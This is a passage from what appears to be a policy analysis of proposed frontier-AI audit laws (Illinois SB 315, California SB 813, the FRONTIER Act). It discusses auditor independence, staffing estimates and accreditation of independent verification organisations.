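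The Illinois ban on financial interests is a weaker protection. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a business partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would count. Compulsory audits are also likely to attract commercial firms that depend on developers' fees.

### Whether there will be enough auditors by 2028

The Illinois audits probably need fewer people than it first seems. Suppose ten developers qualify and each audit takes five people 16 weeks:

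10 × 5 × 16 = 800 weeks of work

At 46 working weeks a year, that is about 17 full-time staff, equal to a third of the technical staff McAleese counted at METR and Apollo. Much of a compliance audit consists of reading records and checking internal controls, which ordinary auditors know how to do. Under the Illinois act, a firm can qualify by having experience "employing or contracting with" experts in frontier safety, so a large accounting firm could supply most of the team and hire a few specialists.

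The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act would need rarer skills because they would have to judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate. If five developers counted as very large and each needed a permanent team of ten, the IVOs would need 50 people, about as many as METR and Apollo had. They could subcontract specialised work, for example to a biology evaluator, but this would not increase the number of experts. The same people would also be in demand for testing under the EU's code.

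These numbers depend heavily on how deep the audits are. If the standard is vague, a developer could meet it with a small team that checks paperwork. There would then be no shortage of auditors, but the audits would reveal little about the developer's models.

SB 315, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act don't provide for training auditors, and they set different rules for judging competence. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence" but has no licence, exam or official approval in advance. A developer picks a firm it considers competent, and the public can judge the choice later from the names and methods in the report. California's criteria could help developers in Illinois choose, but the deadline for publishing them is 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so an organisation that wanted California's recognition first might not have it in time.

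The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed accreditation process. The Commerce Department, advised by expert panels, would examine an applicant's methods, its staff's qualifications and its independence from the AI industry. The applicant would also have to explain how its methods would keep up with new models. Demanding licensing requirements would keep out weak auditors but also reduce the number available at first.

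To avoid punishing companies for a shortage of assessors, the bill would not require very large developers to hire an IVO until a year after the department had licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. But a single available IVO would start that one-year period for all of them. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would report every year on how many licensed IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and what kept others from entering the market.
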